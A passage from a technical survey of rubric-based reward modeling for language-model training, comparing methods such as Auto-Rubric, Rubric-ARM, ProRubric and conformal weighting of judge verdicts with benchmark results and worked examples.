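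Auto-Rubric's five headings work better together, raising Qwen3-8B's average on four benchmarks from 81.8% to 84.6%. But Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that derives principles from preferences without this kind of check, reached 84.5% with the same judge. Auto-Rubric's lead was clearer with the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, where it scored 86.3% against 83.5%.

An ablation on Qwen3-32B measures the effect of testing each rubric on its own pair of responses. Revising every rubric without testing it gave 82.0% on RewardBench2 and 85.8% on RM-Bench, while revising only after a failed test gave 82.3% and 88.1%. The 0.3-point gain on RewardBench2 is within the usual variation between runs, but the 2.3-point gain on RM-Bench is well beyond it. The test therefore seems to help somewhat, though it cannot establish that a rubric generalises. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the same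 approach, verifying criteria and then grouping them, to judges that also look at images.

### Contrasts between strong responses

A pair with one good and one poor response mostly yields criteria that separate good from poor. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training depends more on separating excellent responses from merely good ones. The argument starts from the standard result that, when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained policy multiplies that model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

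The exponential gives high-reward responses most of the influence. If the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, responses from the top tenth make up about 40% of the policy's output after training, and those from the bottom tenth about 0.4%. A rubric that ranks the best van answers in the wrong order therefore teaches the policy to write the wrong kind of answer, while errors in ranking the worst ones barely affect training. In the group's calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly still came close to the best possible result once training had moved the policy a moderate distance.

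Following this argument, the method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt. A judge uses the rubric to score a pool of responses from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart, and the cycle repeats. If the top two answers to the van question both include resale value, the next criterion might be about the charge for ending the lease early. In a published medical example, a new criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis broke a tie between two responses, because only one of them met it.

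The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics derived from different kinds of response pairs. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from several strong models. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, and the last column shows how often a rubric picked the better of two new, fairly strong responses.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong responses |
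|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The fairest test of the theory compares one good pair with one great pair, since both rubrics went through a single round of refinement. The great pair did better on every measure in the table. The larger gains from four pairs also reflect extra rounds of refinement, and the experiment didn't include four good pairs for comparison. GPT-4.1 was deliberately used both to write the rubrics and to judge which responses won, so that differences in taste wouldn't affect the results. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so the smaller improvement there is more independent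 evidence.

Unlike the consistency check, the accuracy column also measures how well the rubrics generalise. The prompts come from the training set, but the responses are new, as they would be during training. Even the refined rubrics often fail to identify the better of two strong responses. Their accuracy stays below 50%, partly because the researchers counted ties as errors.

### Failed reasoning and personal history

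*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) compares failed attempts at technical problems with the correct solutions, rather than using preference pairs. A model first cuts each attempt down to the steps that affected its final answer, so that abandoned ideas do not count as errors. It then compares the shortened attempt with the correct solution and describes what went wrong. Each description comes with a keyword and instructions for recognising the error elsewhere.

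The result is a list of about 250 errors for a whole field, such as chemical engineering. To check a new attempt, a judge picks the relevant keywords, then looks only for the errors filed under them. If it finds one, it marks the attempt as wrong. This is stricter than a weighted rubric, and a single badly worded item can lead the judge to reject a correct solution.

The researchers built the lists from 80% of the problems and tested them on the other 20%, so the test measures generalisation within a field. The lists improved the judge's accuracy by up to 11.6%, mainly because the judge caught more errors. When used as a training signal for Qwen3-4B, the lists nearly matched the results of checking every answer against a known solution, while using less than 20% as many known solutions.

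*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria that fit a single person. Its system, PARL, proposes criteria that describe a sample of a user's past writing, such as product reviews. It can then drop any criterion that some of those same texts fail. Like the checks in OpenRubrics and CDRRM, this one measures how well the criteria fit the examples they came from. PARL uses contrast between texts when the group trains the generator by reinforcement learning. A rubric earns a higher reward if it scores a held-out text by the user higher than AI imitations of that user.

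One version of PARL was trained without the imitations, so its reward depended only on how well the user's own text met the criteria. For Amazon reviews, the generator learned to write criteria that almost any review would pass. All of the users' own reviews met every criterion, but so did nearly all the AI-written ones, including those by a model without the user's history. When the reward included the contrast with imitations, 93.1% of the users' reviews met every criterion, compared with 27.2% of that model's reviews.

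The strongest imitations were much harder to distinguish from real users' writing. They passed 90.5% of the time on Amazon reviews, 2.6 points below the real users. The gap was 7.8 points for Reddit posts and 1.8 for news headlines. Contrast keeps PARL's criteria from becoming empty, but they still capture little that a well-trained imitator misses.

### When the obvious difference is the wrong one

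The main objection to all these methods is that the most visible difference between two responses may not be the one that matters. A generator may base a criterion on the table in response A and miss the resale value, and checking the criterion against the same pair cannot reveal the mistake.

Auto-Rubric's results suggest that this risk is real. Its heading for clarity and structure favoured one response in 98% of held-out pairs but agreed with the label in only 65% of those cases. Yet removing the heading lowered accuracy by about 7 points, more than removing any other heading did. Visible qualities are often part of what makes a response better, so a generator cannot simply leave them out of its criteria.

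OpenRubrics requires general principles, which excludes accidental details such as names and figures but not a criterion like "uses clear formatting", which is already general. The paper acknowledges that its rubrics may inherit biases from the models and datasets used to make them. CDRRM addresses the problem more directly by requiring quotations and links to the prompt. In one of its coding examples, the prompt asks for a function called "int_to_mini_romank", and the worse response leaves off the final "k". A judge without a rubric mistook the correct name for a typo, whereas CDRRM's rubric required the exact name.

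In another of its examples, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website, and the worse response is long, full of headings and cut off mid-sentence. The rubric rightly requires a complete summary, but its second rule forbids headings and bullet points the user did not request, so an excellent summary with headings would fail it. That rule describes a visible difference between these two responses but has little to do with what makes a summary good.

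Pooling many pairs, as Auto-Rubric does, should help if accidental differences rarely recur. But the coding rate favours criteria that are unlike the others, including odd ones that come from a single pair. Selecting criteria this way still beat choosing them at random by 3.2 points on RewardBench2, and training with the finished rubric did not simply reward style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the resulting policy's win rate rose from 54.2% to 57.0% when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, while the win rate of a policy trained with the Skywork reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%.

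Zhang and colleagues use two strong responses, but their analysis offers little support for the expectation that this leaves fewer obvious flaws to distract the generator. Changes that moved a rubric's focus from superficial to substantive qualities were about as common with good pairs (51.8%) as with great ones (48.2%). The most reliable way to expose an accidental criterion is to test it on responses that weren't used to write it. If the accountant preferred response A for its resale calculation rather than its table, other answers with tables should do no better than answers without them.

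## Training a model to write rubrics

The generators in OpenRubrics and CDRRM learned by imitating rubrics written by larger models. Imitation teaches a small model to write similar rubrics, but it doesn't measure whether a new rubric works. Reinforcement learning can add that measurement by scoring the model's rubrics instead of responses. Scoring them is hard because nobody can say which rubric for the van question is correct.

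Researchers therefore score a rubric by its effects. Most often, they reward the generator when its rubric leads a judge to choose the preferred response, the same consistency check that OpenRubrics used as a filter. In most of these methods, the generator receives only the prompt, so it can't tailor its criteria to the two responses being compared. Regularly asking for tables, for example, raises its reward only if preferred responses tend to have tables across thousands of prompts.

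The reward signal is still coarse, because a rubric with one good criterion and twelve uninformative ones can receive the same reward as the good criterion alone.

### Human preferences over research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write rubrics for long research reports. Their dataset has 5,651 queries. For each query, they kept the two best reports written by AI agents, since a model learns little about fine distinctions from a pair with an obvious loser. At least three of sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared each pair, and the majority vote determined which report was preferred.

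The guidelines suggest 10 to 15 minutes per comparison, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours in total. At that rate, each query takes 30 to 45 minutes of expert time, compared with at least 8 hours per case for the physicians who wrote rubrics for ClinConsensus.

The generator reads the query and writes a weighted rubric in the format of Rubrics as Rewards. GRPO then trains it on the sum of three rewards:

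- **Preference consistency.** Qwen3-235B rates both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion. The rubric earns +1 if the weighted average is higher for the preferred report, and −1 otherwise.
- **A model's rating.** A model reads the query and the rubric, without the reports, and rates the rubric's design from 0 to 4.
- **Valid format.** A rubric that software cannot parse loses 1 point.

Under this scheme, a high rating can make up for a wrong ranking. A rubric rated 4 that ranks the pair wrongly gets 3 points, the same as a rubric rated 2 that ranks it correctly. The ablations show how much each part contributes. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the rubric scored the preferred report higher. The generator is Qwen3-30B-A3B in all but the first two rows. The last column shows how an agent trained with the rubrics scored on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research queries.

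| Source of the rubric | Agreement with experts | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Prompted | 58.5% | not tested |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, model's rating only | 61.5% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, preferences only | 64.8% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards | 65.7% | 49.3 |

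Most of the gain comes from the human preferences. Adding the other rewards raises agreement by 0.9 points, about five of the roughly 565 test pairs, which could easily be due to chance. Even the lead of almost 5 points over GPT-5 is only about 28 pairs. The choice of algorithm matters nearly as much. When Lv and colleagues replaced GRPO with GSPO, a closely related algorithm, agreement fell to 62.0%, although the rewards during training were almost identical.

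They treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree with each other, as a practical ceiling. That is probably too low, because the test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's opinion. A good rubric could agree with those labels more often than two experts agree.

The agent scored 41.8 without rubric training. Training with GPT-5's rubrics added 1.6 points, while training with the trained generator's rubrics added 7.5, a much wider gap than one would expect from the agreement figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the agent's reports, so the result still needs confirmation from human readers.

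The rubrics are less specific than the method's name implies. For a report on common network failures, the published example gives its highest weight to covering several failures, analysing each one and having a clear structure. Most of its 13 criteria would fit a report on common car faults if the nouns were changed. The published prompt specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with penalties of −1 or −2 for errors, although the paper presents the number of criteria and the use of penalties as learned in training.

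### Training the generator and the judge in turn

A rubric's reward also depends on the judge. If the judge misreads a good criterion, the generator learns to avoid it. Lv and colleagues used a large, fixed judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead trained a small judge along with the generator. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. Both first learn by imitation, then go through three rounds of reinforcement learning on separate parts of the OpenRubrics data. One round works as follows:

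1. The generator, held fixed, writes one rubric for each prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and both responses in random order, comments on every criterion and picks a winner. It earns a reward for matching the preference label and another for following the required format. GRPO updates only the judge.
3. The judge is now held fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for each prompt, the judge applies each one once, and a rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred response and 0 if not. GRPO updates only the generator.

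In the van example, suppose the generator writes six rubrics in step 3, and the judge picks response A with the two that mention resale value and B with the other four. The update makes the generator more likely to write rubrics like those two. If the judge were changing at the same time, a rubric might succeed or fail because of the judge's latest update rather than the rubric's content.

The paper supports this schedule with a calculation of how noisy each side's updates are. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks correctly with a given rubric, and let *u* be the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict (*u*ⱼ) or of the rubric (*u*ᵣ). The variances of the two updates are

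judge, with the rubric fixed: *p*(1 − *p*)‖*u*ⱼ‖²

generator, with the judge fixed: average of *p*(1 − *p*)‖*u*ᵣ‖² + variance of *p* *u*ᵣ across rubrics

The *p*(1 − *p*) terms reflect the randomness of a single verdict. The generator has an extra term because each rubric it tries has a different chance of success and pulls the update in a different direction. The generator's updates are therefore noisier than the judge's unless its gradients are much smaller, so Xu and colleagues train the judge first to give the generator a steadier signal.

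Reversing the order lowered the average on ten sets of response pairs from 74.8% to 72.4%. About three quarters of that drop comes from one set, which tests precise instructions. The ablations don't include training both sides at once, so holding one side fixed is supported by the argument but not by a measured comparison.

Rubric-ARM's 74.8% is 4.7 points above Rubric-RM, the OpenRubrics system trained only by imitation, and 3.5 points above the prompted pair of GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. No experiment pairs the new generator with the old judge or the old generator with the new judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better rubrics. Policies also improved, but by less. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 80.4% on IFEval with Rubric-ARM and 79.5% with Rubric-RM.

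Rubric-ARM's rubrics are static by the definition used here, though surveys of the field class it as an online method. Its training updates the generator and the judge, which both learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. Policy training starts only after they are finished, and the policy's responses never lead to new criteria. The finished generator runs at temperature 0, meaning that it always chooses the most likely next word, so a prompt should get the same rubric throughout policy training.

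A successor, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), scores each response on its own instead of comparing two. This suits GRPO, but yes/no verdicts produce many ties, so the method replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge assigns a 95% probability that one van answer covers resale value and a 60% probability that another does, the answers score 0.9 and 0.2 on that criterion instead of 1 each.

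On InFoBench, using the judge's probabilities settled 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 when random numbers replaced them. On IFBench, the probabilities settled 68 of 115 ties correctly and random numbers settled 67, so the judge's confidence was no better than chance there. A penalty for long or repetitive rubrics, which addresses the problem of empty criteria, raised the system's average from 72.3% to 73.1%.

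RubricARROW averaged 69.3% before reinforcement learning and 73.1% after. Jiang and colleagues describe 73.1% as the best average among comparable open models, but their main table omits Rubric-ARM, whose paper reports 74.8% on the same ten sets. RubricARROW scores responses one at a time, which is a harder task, so its lower average doesn't mean it is worse than Rubric-ARM.

### Rubrics that another model can use

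Some judges write a rubric, apply it and give a verdict in one pass. If training rewards only the verdict, the model can pick a winner first and then write criteria to justify the choice. In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with Proxy-GRM, a judge for tasks with images. A second, fixed model, the proxy, receives the question, image, rubric and both responses, and must work out which response people preferred. The judge gains or loses one point depending on whether its own verdict is correct, and another depending on whether the proxy's is. It also gains half a point for correct format.

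With the proxy's reward, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 72.2% to 75.2%. It rose by 0.3 points on a second benchmark and did not rise on a third. The proxy worked best when it was trained only by imitation to follow rubrics. Training it further to reach the correct verdict lowered the VL-RewardBench result to 73.4%, perhaps because a proxy that can find the better response without help from the rubric will reward almost any rubric.

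The researchers also gave the finished rubrics to other models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43.3% of VL-RewardBench pairs correctly with its own rubrics, 66.4% with rubrics from the judge trained without a proxy, and 66.8% with those from the full method. The proxy therefore added only 0.4 points for this model, and it added at most 2 points on this benchmark for the other two models tested.

This generator, unlike those of Lv and Xu, reads both responses before it writes, so it shares CDRRM's weakness. A criterion that fits only the pair at hand, such as the one about the table, can reveal to the proxy which response is preferred and earn the full reward. The proxy and the judge are also built from the same base model, so they may overlook the same flaws.

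### Rubrics for writing training data

*Optimsyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write rubrics for creating training examples rather than grading responses. The generator receives a document, such as a medical abstract, and writes a rubric. A large model then follows the rubric to turn the document into a question and answer. The generator's reward is an estimate of how much training on that pair would help a particular target model, and rubric training uses no preferences or judge.

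The estimate compares two directions in the space of the target model's parameters. One is the direction in which the new example would push them, and the other is the direction that would reduce the model's error on a set of validation questions. For a new example *z* and a validation example *z′*, the estimated influence is

influence = sum over saved versions of the model of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two directions)

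The cosine is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. A pair that fails basic checks on format, triviality or safety gets −0.1 instead. When Fan and colleagues trained the target model on random subsets of the generated data, average estimated influence explained a little over half of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.57 and 0.54).

Training on the finished medical data raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 46.0% to 57.0% on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, and from 51.5% to 58.8% on MedQA, a medical exam. The reward's validation questions came from MedQA's official test split. The paper reports almost no overlap with the benchmark questions, but the MedQA gain is still weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of medical question. The main results compare the data with other datasets, not with data from the same pipeline before the generator was trained, so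 they don't show how much better rubrics contributed.

### Training compared with prompting

Prompting takes no computing to set up, so a trained generator saves computing only when it is used on many prompts. Rubric-ARM handled 100 comparisons in 33.5 seconds with two small models. Training takes much more computing, most of it for judging. Lv and colleagues trained their generator on 8 GPUs and their agents on 32, and used another 192 to run the model that applied and rated the rubrics. Training a generator would rarely be worthwhile for a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

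Training a generator, unlike prompting, also requires labels, either preference pairs or, for OptimSyn, validation questions with known answers. The generator will learn any biases in those labels. Lv's guidelines warn the experts not to favour length, formatting or the number of citations, because the reward doesn't distinguish such a bias from good judgment.

Evidence on transfer to new domains is encouraging but limited. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% on a benchmark of creative and practical writing, which its training data didn't cover, against 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 61.0% for a prompted Claude 4 Opus. OptimSyn's generator, trained for an 8-billion-parameter model, also produced useful data for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Lv's test pairs cover the same topics as the training pairs, so they don't measure transfer to a new field.

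Prompting still has the advantage that a team can switch to a better model the day it comes out. In Lv's experiments, moving from a prompted Qwen3-14B to a prompted GPT-5 raised agreement with the experts from 56.1% to 60.8%, while training Qwen3-14B raised it to 65.2%. Training helped more than the upgrade, but GPT-5 dates from 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. In Rubric-ARM's own paper, an off-the-shelf Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task, already beats it, averaging 78.5% on the ten sets. A team that has trained a generator can reuse its preference labels to train a newer model, but it has to pay for the computing again.

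## The forms criteria take and how they are combined

Anyone who builds a rubric generator, prompted or trained, has to decide what kind of criteria it should write and how to turn the judge's verdicts into a score. Either decision can change which response comes out ahead, even when the criteria ask for the same things. These are the common forms:

| Form | Example for the van question |
|---|---|
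| Yes/no item | Subtracts the expected resale value from the cost of buying |
| Graded scale | Cost comparison: 5 if it includes every major cost, 3 if it leaves out one, 1 if it leaves out more |
| Negative item | Claims that leasing is always cheaper for a business (−3) |
| Tree | "Cost" (weight 3), containing separate items on resale value, tax and repairs |
| General list | "Contains no factual errors", for this question and every other |

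### Yes/no items and graded scales

A yes/no item is the simplest for the judge to decide, but it doesn't record how fully an answer meets the criterion. An answer that gets the resale value slightly wrong and one that never mentions it may both receive a "no". A graded scale can separate them, but the judge then has to choose between neighbouring levels.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried both yes/no and graded items on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no item, factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded items such as helpfulness. On the graded items, it was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. The gap in exact matches overstates the advantage of yes/no items, because a judge with only two options agrees with the label more often by chance.

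Graded scales also need careful descriptions of each level. A rubric for Korean essays in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives 5 points if the evidence is appropriate, 3 if at least one piece is inappropriate, and 1 if two or more are. An essay with two inappropriate pieces therefore fits the descriptions for both 3 and 1. Of 1,440 scores in the study, 47 fell between the printed levels, where the rubric has no descriptions.

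Yes/no items have the opposite problem. They produce too few distinct scores, which causes the ties that RubricARROW was designed to break. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, asked a Mistral-7B judge to rank groups of responses by how many criteria each one truly met. Yes/no verdicts reproduced the whole order in 31.4% of groups, while the judge's confidence, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", did so in 75.3%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 62.8% and 84.9%.

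### Negative items and trees

A negative item lets a rubric penalise a specific error, which a list of desirable facts cannot do, but someone has to anticipate the error. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative items, which they call pitfalls, from their generated rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with them included. They suggest that a generator struggles to guess which mistakes a policy will make. Some later methods address this problem by writing penalties during training. In Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, a rubric with only negative items also gives an empty answer full marks, because the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

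A tree groups criteria under weighted headings. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, the score for each heading, or dimension, is the weighted average of its criteria, and the total is the weighted average of the dimensions. Splitting a heading such as "Cost" into ten items therefore doesn't give it more influence. The drawback is that each item's influence depends on the other items under its heading. If "Cost" carries three quarters of the total weight and has three equal items, each counts for a quarter of the total score; with six equal items, each counts for an eighth. *RUBAS* also marks some criteria as non-negotiable, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score.

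### General lists and instance-specific rubrics

A general list is easy to maintain because one person can check its few items, which serve every prompt. Nobody can check 20,000 separate rubrics that closely. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four items, which ask whether a response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. Policies trained with this list did worse than those trained with instance-specific rubrics. Their explanation is that general items miss what a particular prompt requires.

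The fixed list leaves most of the assessment to the judge model. To decide whether an answer about sodium bicarbonate "contains correct information", GPT-4o-mini has to supply the right dose itself, whereas the instance-specific rubric includes it. The model that generated that rubric was given a reference answer, so the comparison measures the value of the reference as well as of writing a rubric for each prompt. The fixed list also gave all its items equal weight.

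General lists have been more useful for choosing between two responses. For example, Auto-Rubric's five headings raised a judge's average accuracy by almost three points.

### Separate verdicts or a single grade

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring responses with instance-specific rubrics. In the *explicit* variant, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights. In the *implicit* variant, the judge reads the whole rubric, including labels such as "Essential", and gives the response one grade from 1 to 10.

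As a middle course, the judge can read the whole rubric at once but still return a verdict on each criterion. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, does this to reduce computation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) prefers judging each criterion separately because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

The implicit variant gave the best results overall. It needs no hand-tuned weights, and it lets the judge account for how the criteria affect one another. For example, the judge could detect that a response "compares total costs" but leaves out resale value, which makes the comparison unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, which found that on tasks that demand completeness, judges that grade a response as a whole with a detailed rubric can outperform judges that check items one by one,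 because separate checks may miss an overall omission.

The explicit variant may also have done worse because its pitfalls were worded inconsistently. It adds 0.9 to the sum whenever a response meets a pitfall criterion, but the published prompt for medical rubrics instructs the generator to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describe faults. Unless someone reworded these items before scoring, responses gained points for their faults. A judge giving a single grade would probably have understood that these items described faults.

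A single grade is much harder to audit because, like a grade given without a rubric, it doesn't show why the response lost marks. If each criterion gets its own verdict, a reviewer can correct a mistaken verdict and recalculate the score, test individual criteria, or try new weights without running the judge again. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice between the two methods to the user, since separate verdicts are easier to interpret.

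### When easy points replace an essential one

Weighted sums have a more basic problem. Suppose the van rubric has these four criteria:

- Compares the total cost of leasing and buying (5)
- Explains the tax treatment (3)
- States the charge for ending the lease early (3)
- Mentions mileage limits (1)

A response that misses only the cost comparison scores 7/12 (0.58), while one that makes a sound comparison and covers nothing else scores 5/12 (0.42). Raising the comparison's weight from 5 to 8 reverses the order, with scores of 0.47 and 0.53, but the response without a comparison still gets almost half the points. During training, a policy that can't do the comparison can keep raising its reward through the easier items.

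*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with weighted sums and scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Their *coverage* score uses criteria written for the individual conversation, and their *appropriateness* score uses the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

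The rubrics created this incentive before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

### Criteria that must all hold

Their remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for but stops scoring each one alone:

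1. A model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. The model rewrites each dimension as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a fault such as delaying urgent care that voids the dimension whatever else the answer contains.
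3. Each dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, with minus signs ignored. The judge awards all of it or none.

If the van rubric's first two criteria form one dimension (weight 8) and the last two another (weight 4), the response without a cost comparison falls from 0.58 to 4/12, or 0.33, because it no longer gets credit for its section on tax. Grouping therefore changes how much a policy gains by learning an easy item. Suppose the policy compares total costs in 20% of its answers, independently of whether it covers tax. Going from never covering tax to always covering it adds 3/12, or 0.25, to the average score under a weighted sum, but 0.2 × 8/12, or 0.13, under grouping. If the policy compares costs in 90% of its answers, the gain under grouping is 0.60.

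The researchers then varied one thing at a time. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training signal | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one grade for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
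| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weights of important criteria and halving the length limit recover almost none, so neither poor weights nor long answers explain the drop. ProRubric does no better here than a single grade for the whole rubric, though it has the advantage of showing which dimension failed. Partial credit works about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. None of the successful variants scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

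Putting everything into one dimension weakened the training signal. In about two thirds of the groups of responses, every response received the same reward, which provides no learning signal for GRPO.

ProRubric reduces the problem but does not remove it, because points in one dimension can still make up for a failure in another. Every policy in the table that was trained by reinforcement learning still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80% of the cases it decided. ProRubric also scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, where the goal is broad coverage. In writing, the weighted sum improved appropriateness, so ProRubric had no collapse to prevent.

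A stricter remedy makes the essential criteria a condition for any reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply this rule to tasks with images. Programs score the criteria that have a checkable answer, and a judge scores the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. The method rescales these scores within each group of responses, then sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The van answer without a cost comparison would get nothing. But if every response in the group had the same gap, all would score zero and the policy would learn nothing about tax or mileage either. The full system beat training on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

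*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another to adjust each score. For example, a response might get little credit for explaining how tax affects the total cost if it never worked out the total. A graph can express finer relations than a group can, but a person or model has to identify those relations.

### Setting the weights

Weights usually come either from numbers that the generator assigns or from labels that researchers convert into numbers. Gunjal and colleagues' generator produces both numbers and labels, but their explicit variant uses only the labels, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

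This choice can greatly change a criterion's influence on the score. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the generator gave the one pitfall a weight of −1 and the positive criteria weights totalling 22, so the pitfall can move the score by less than 5%. With the converted labels, the same pitfall accounts for 17% of the total. Neither figure is based on evidence of how much the mistake matters. In a test on HealthBench, the policy scored 37.2% with the importance labels and slightly more, 38.8%, without them. It scored 34.9% when only the Essential criteria were kept, so the additional criteria helped.

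Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence when the judge gives confidence scores instead of yes/no verdicts. Suppose the score for resale value is 20 points higher, on average, when a response meets that criterion, but the score for tax is only 5 points higher when a response meets that one. Resale value then has four times the influence. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores and make these gaps exactly equal. The share of groups ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because enlarging a small gap also enlarges the noise around it.

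Clipping worked better, raising the share of perfect rankings to 77.2%. It splits all the scores in a group of responses into a low and a high cluster, then moves any score below the low cluster's median or above the high cluster's median to that median. This limits the influence of one extreme score on the ranking. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training on writing prompts, 45.8 after training with raw scores, and 52.2 after training with clipped scores.

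Fan and colleagues also report that a benchmark's own importance weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings. But the correct ranking in that test is based on an unweighted count of the criteria each response meets, so the test favours equal weights and is poor evidence against weighting by importance.

### Weighting by the judge's uncertainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose giving less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure about. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with past cases whose correct answers are known:

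1. The judge decides on each criterion six times, each time with a differently worded prompt. The majority becomes the verdict.
2. The distance *d* is the share of the six votes that went against the majority. It is 0 if all six agree and 1/3 if the vote is four to two.
3. The researchers run the same six prompts on about 2,000 criteria with known verdicts. For each one, they record the share of votes that were wrong.
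4. The weight of the new verdict is

weight = (1 + number of known cases with a wrong share of at least *d*) ÷ (1 + number of known cases)

A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. If at least 1/3 of the votes were wrong in 10% of the known cases, a four-to-two verdict gets a weight of about 0.1. If the known cases resemble the new ones, a verdict will be both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time. The weights for each response are then divided by their sum.

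In the paper's example, an anxious user asks for help with a job interview. The judge credits a warm, practical answer with three of five criteria and a curt one with four, because it wrongly gives the curt answer the point for empathy. If the empathy criterion's weight falls to 0.1 for both answers and the other weights stay at 1, the warm answer scores 0.73 and the curt one 0.76. The curt answer still leads, but by 0.02 instead of 0.20. Reversing the order would take a corrected verdict from the majority vote or different weights on the other criteria.

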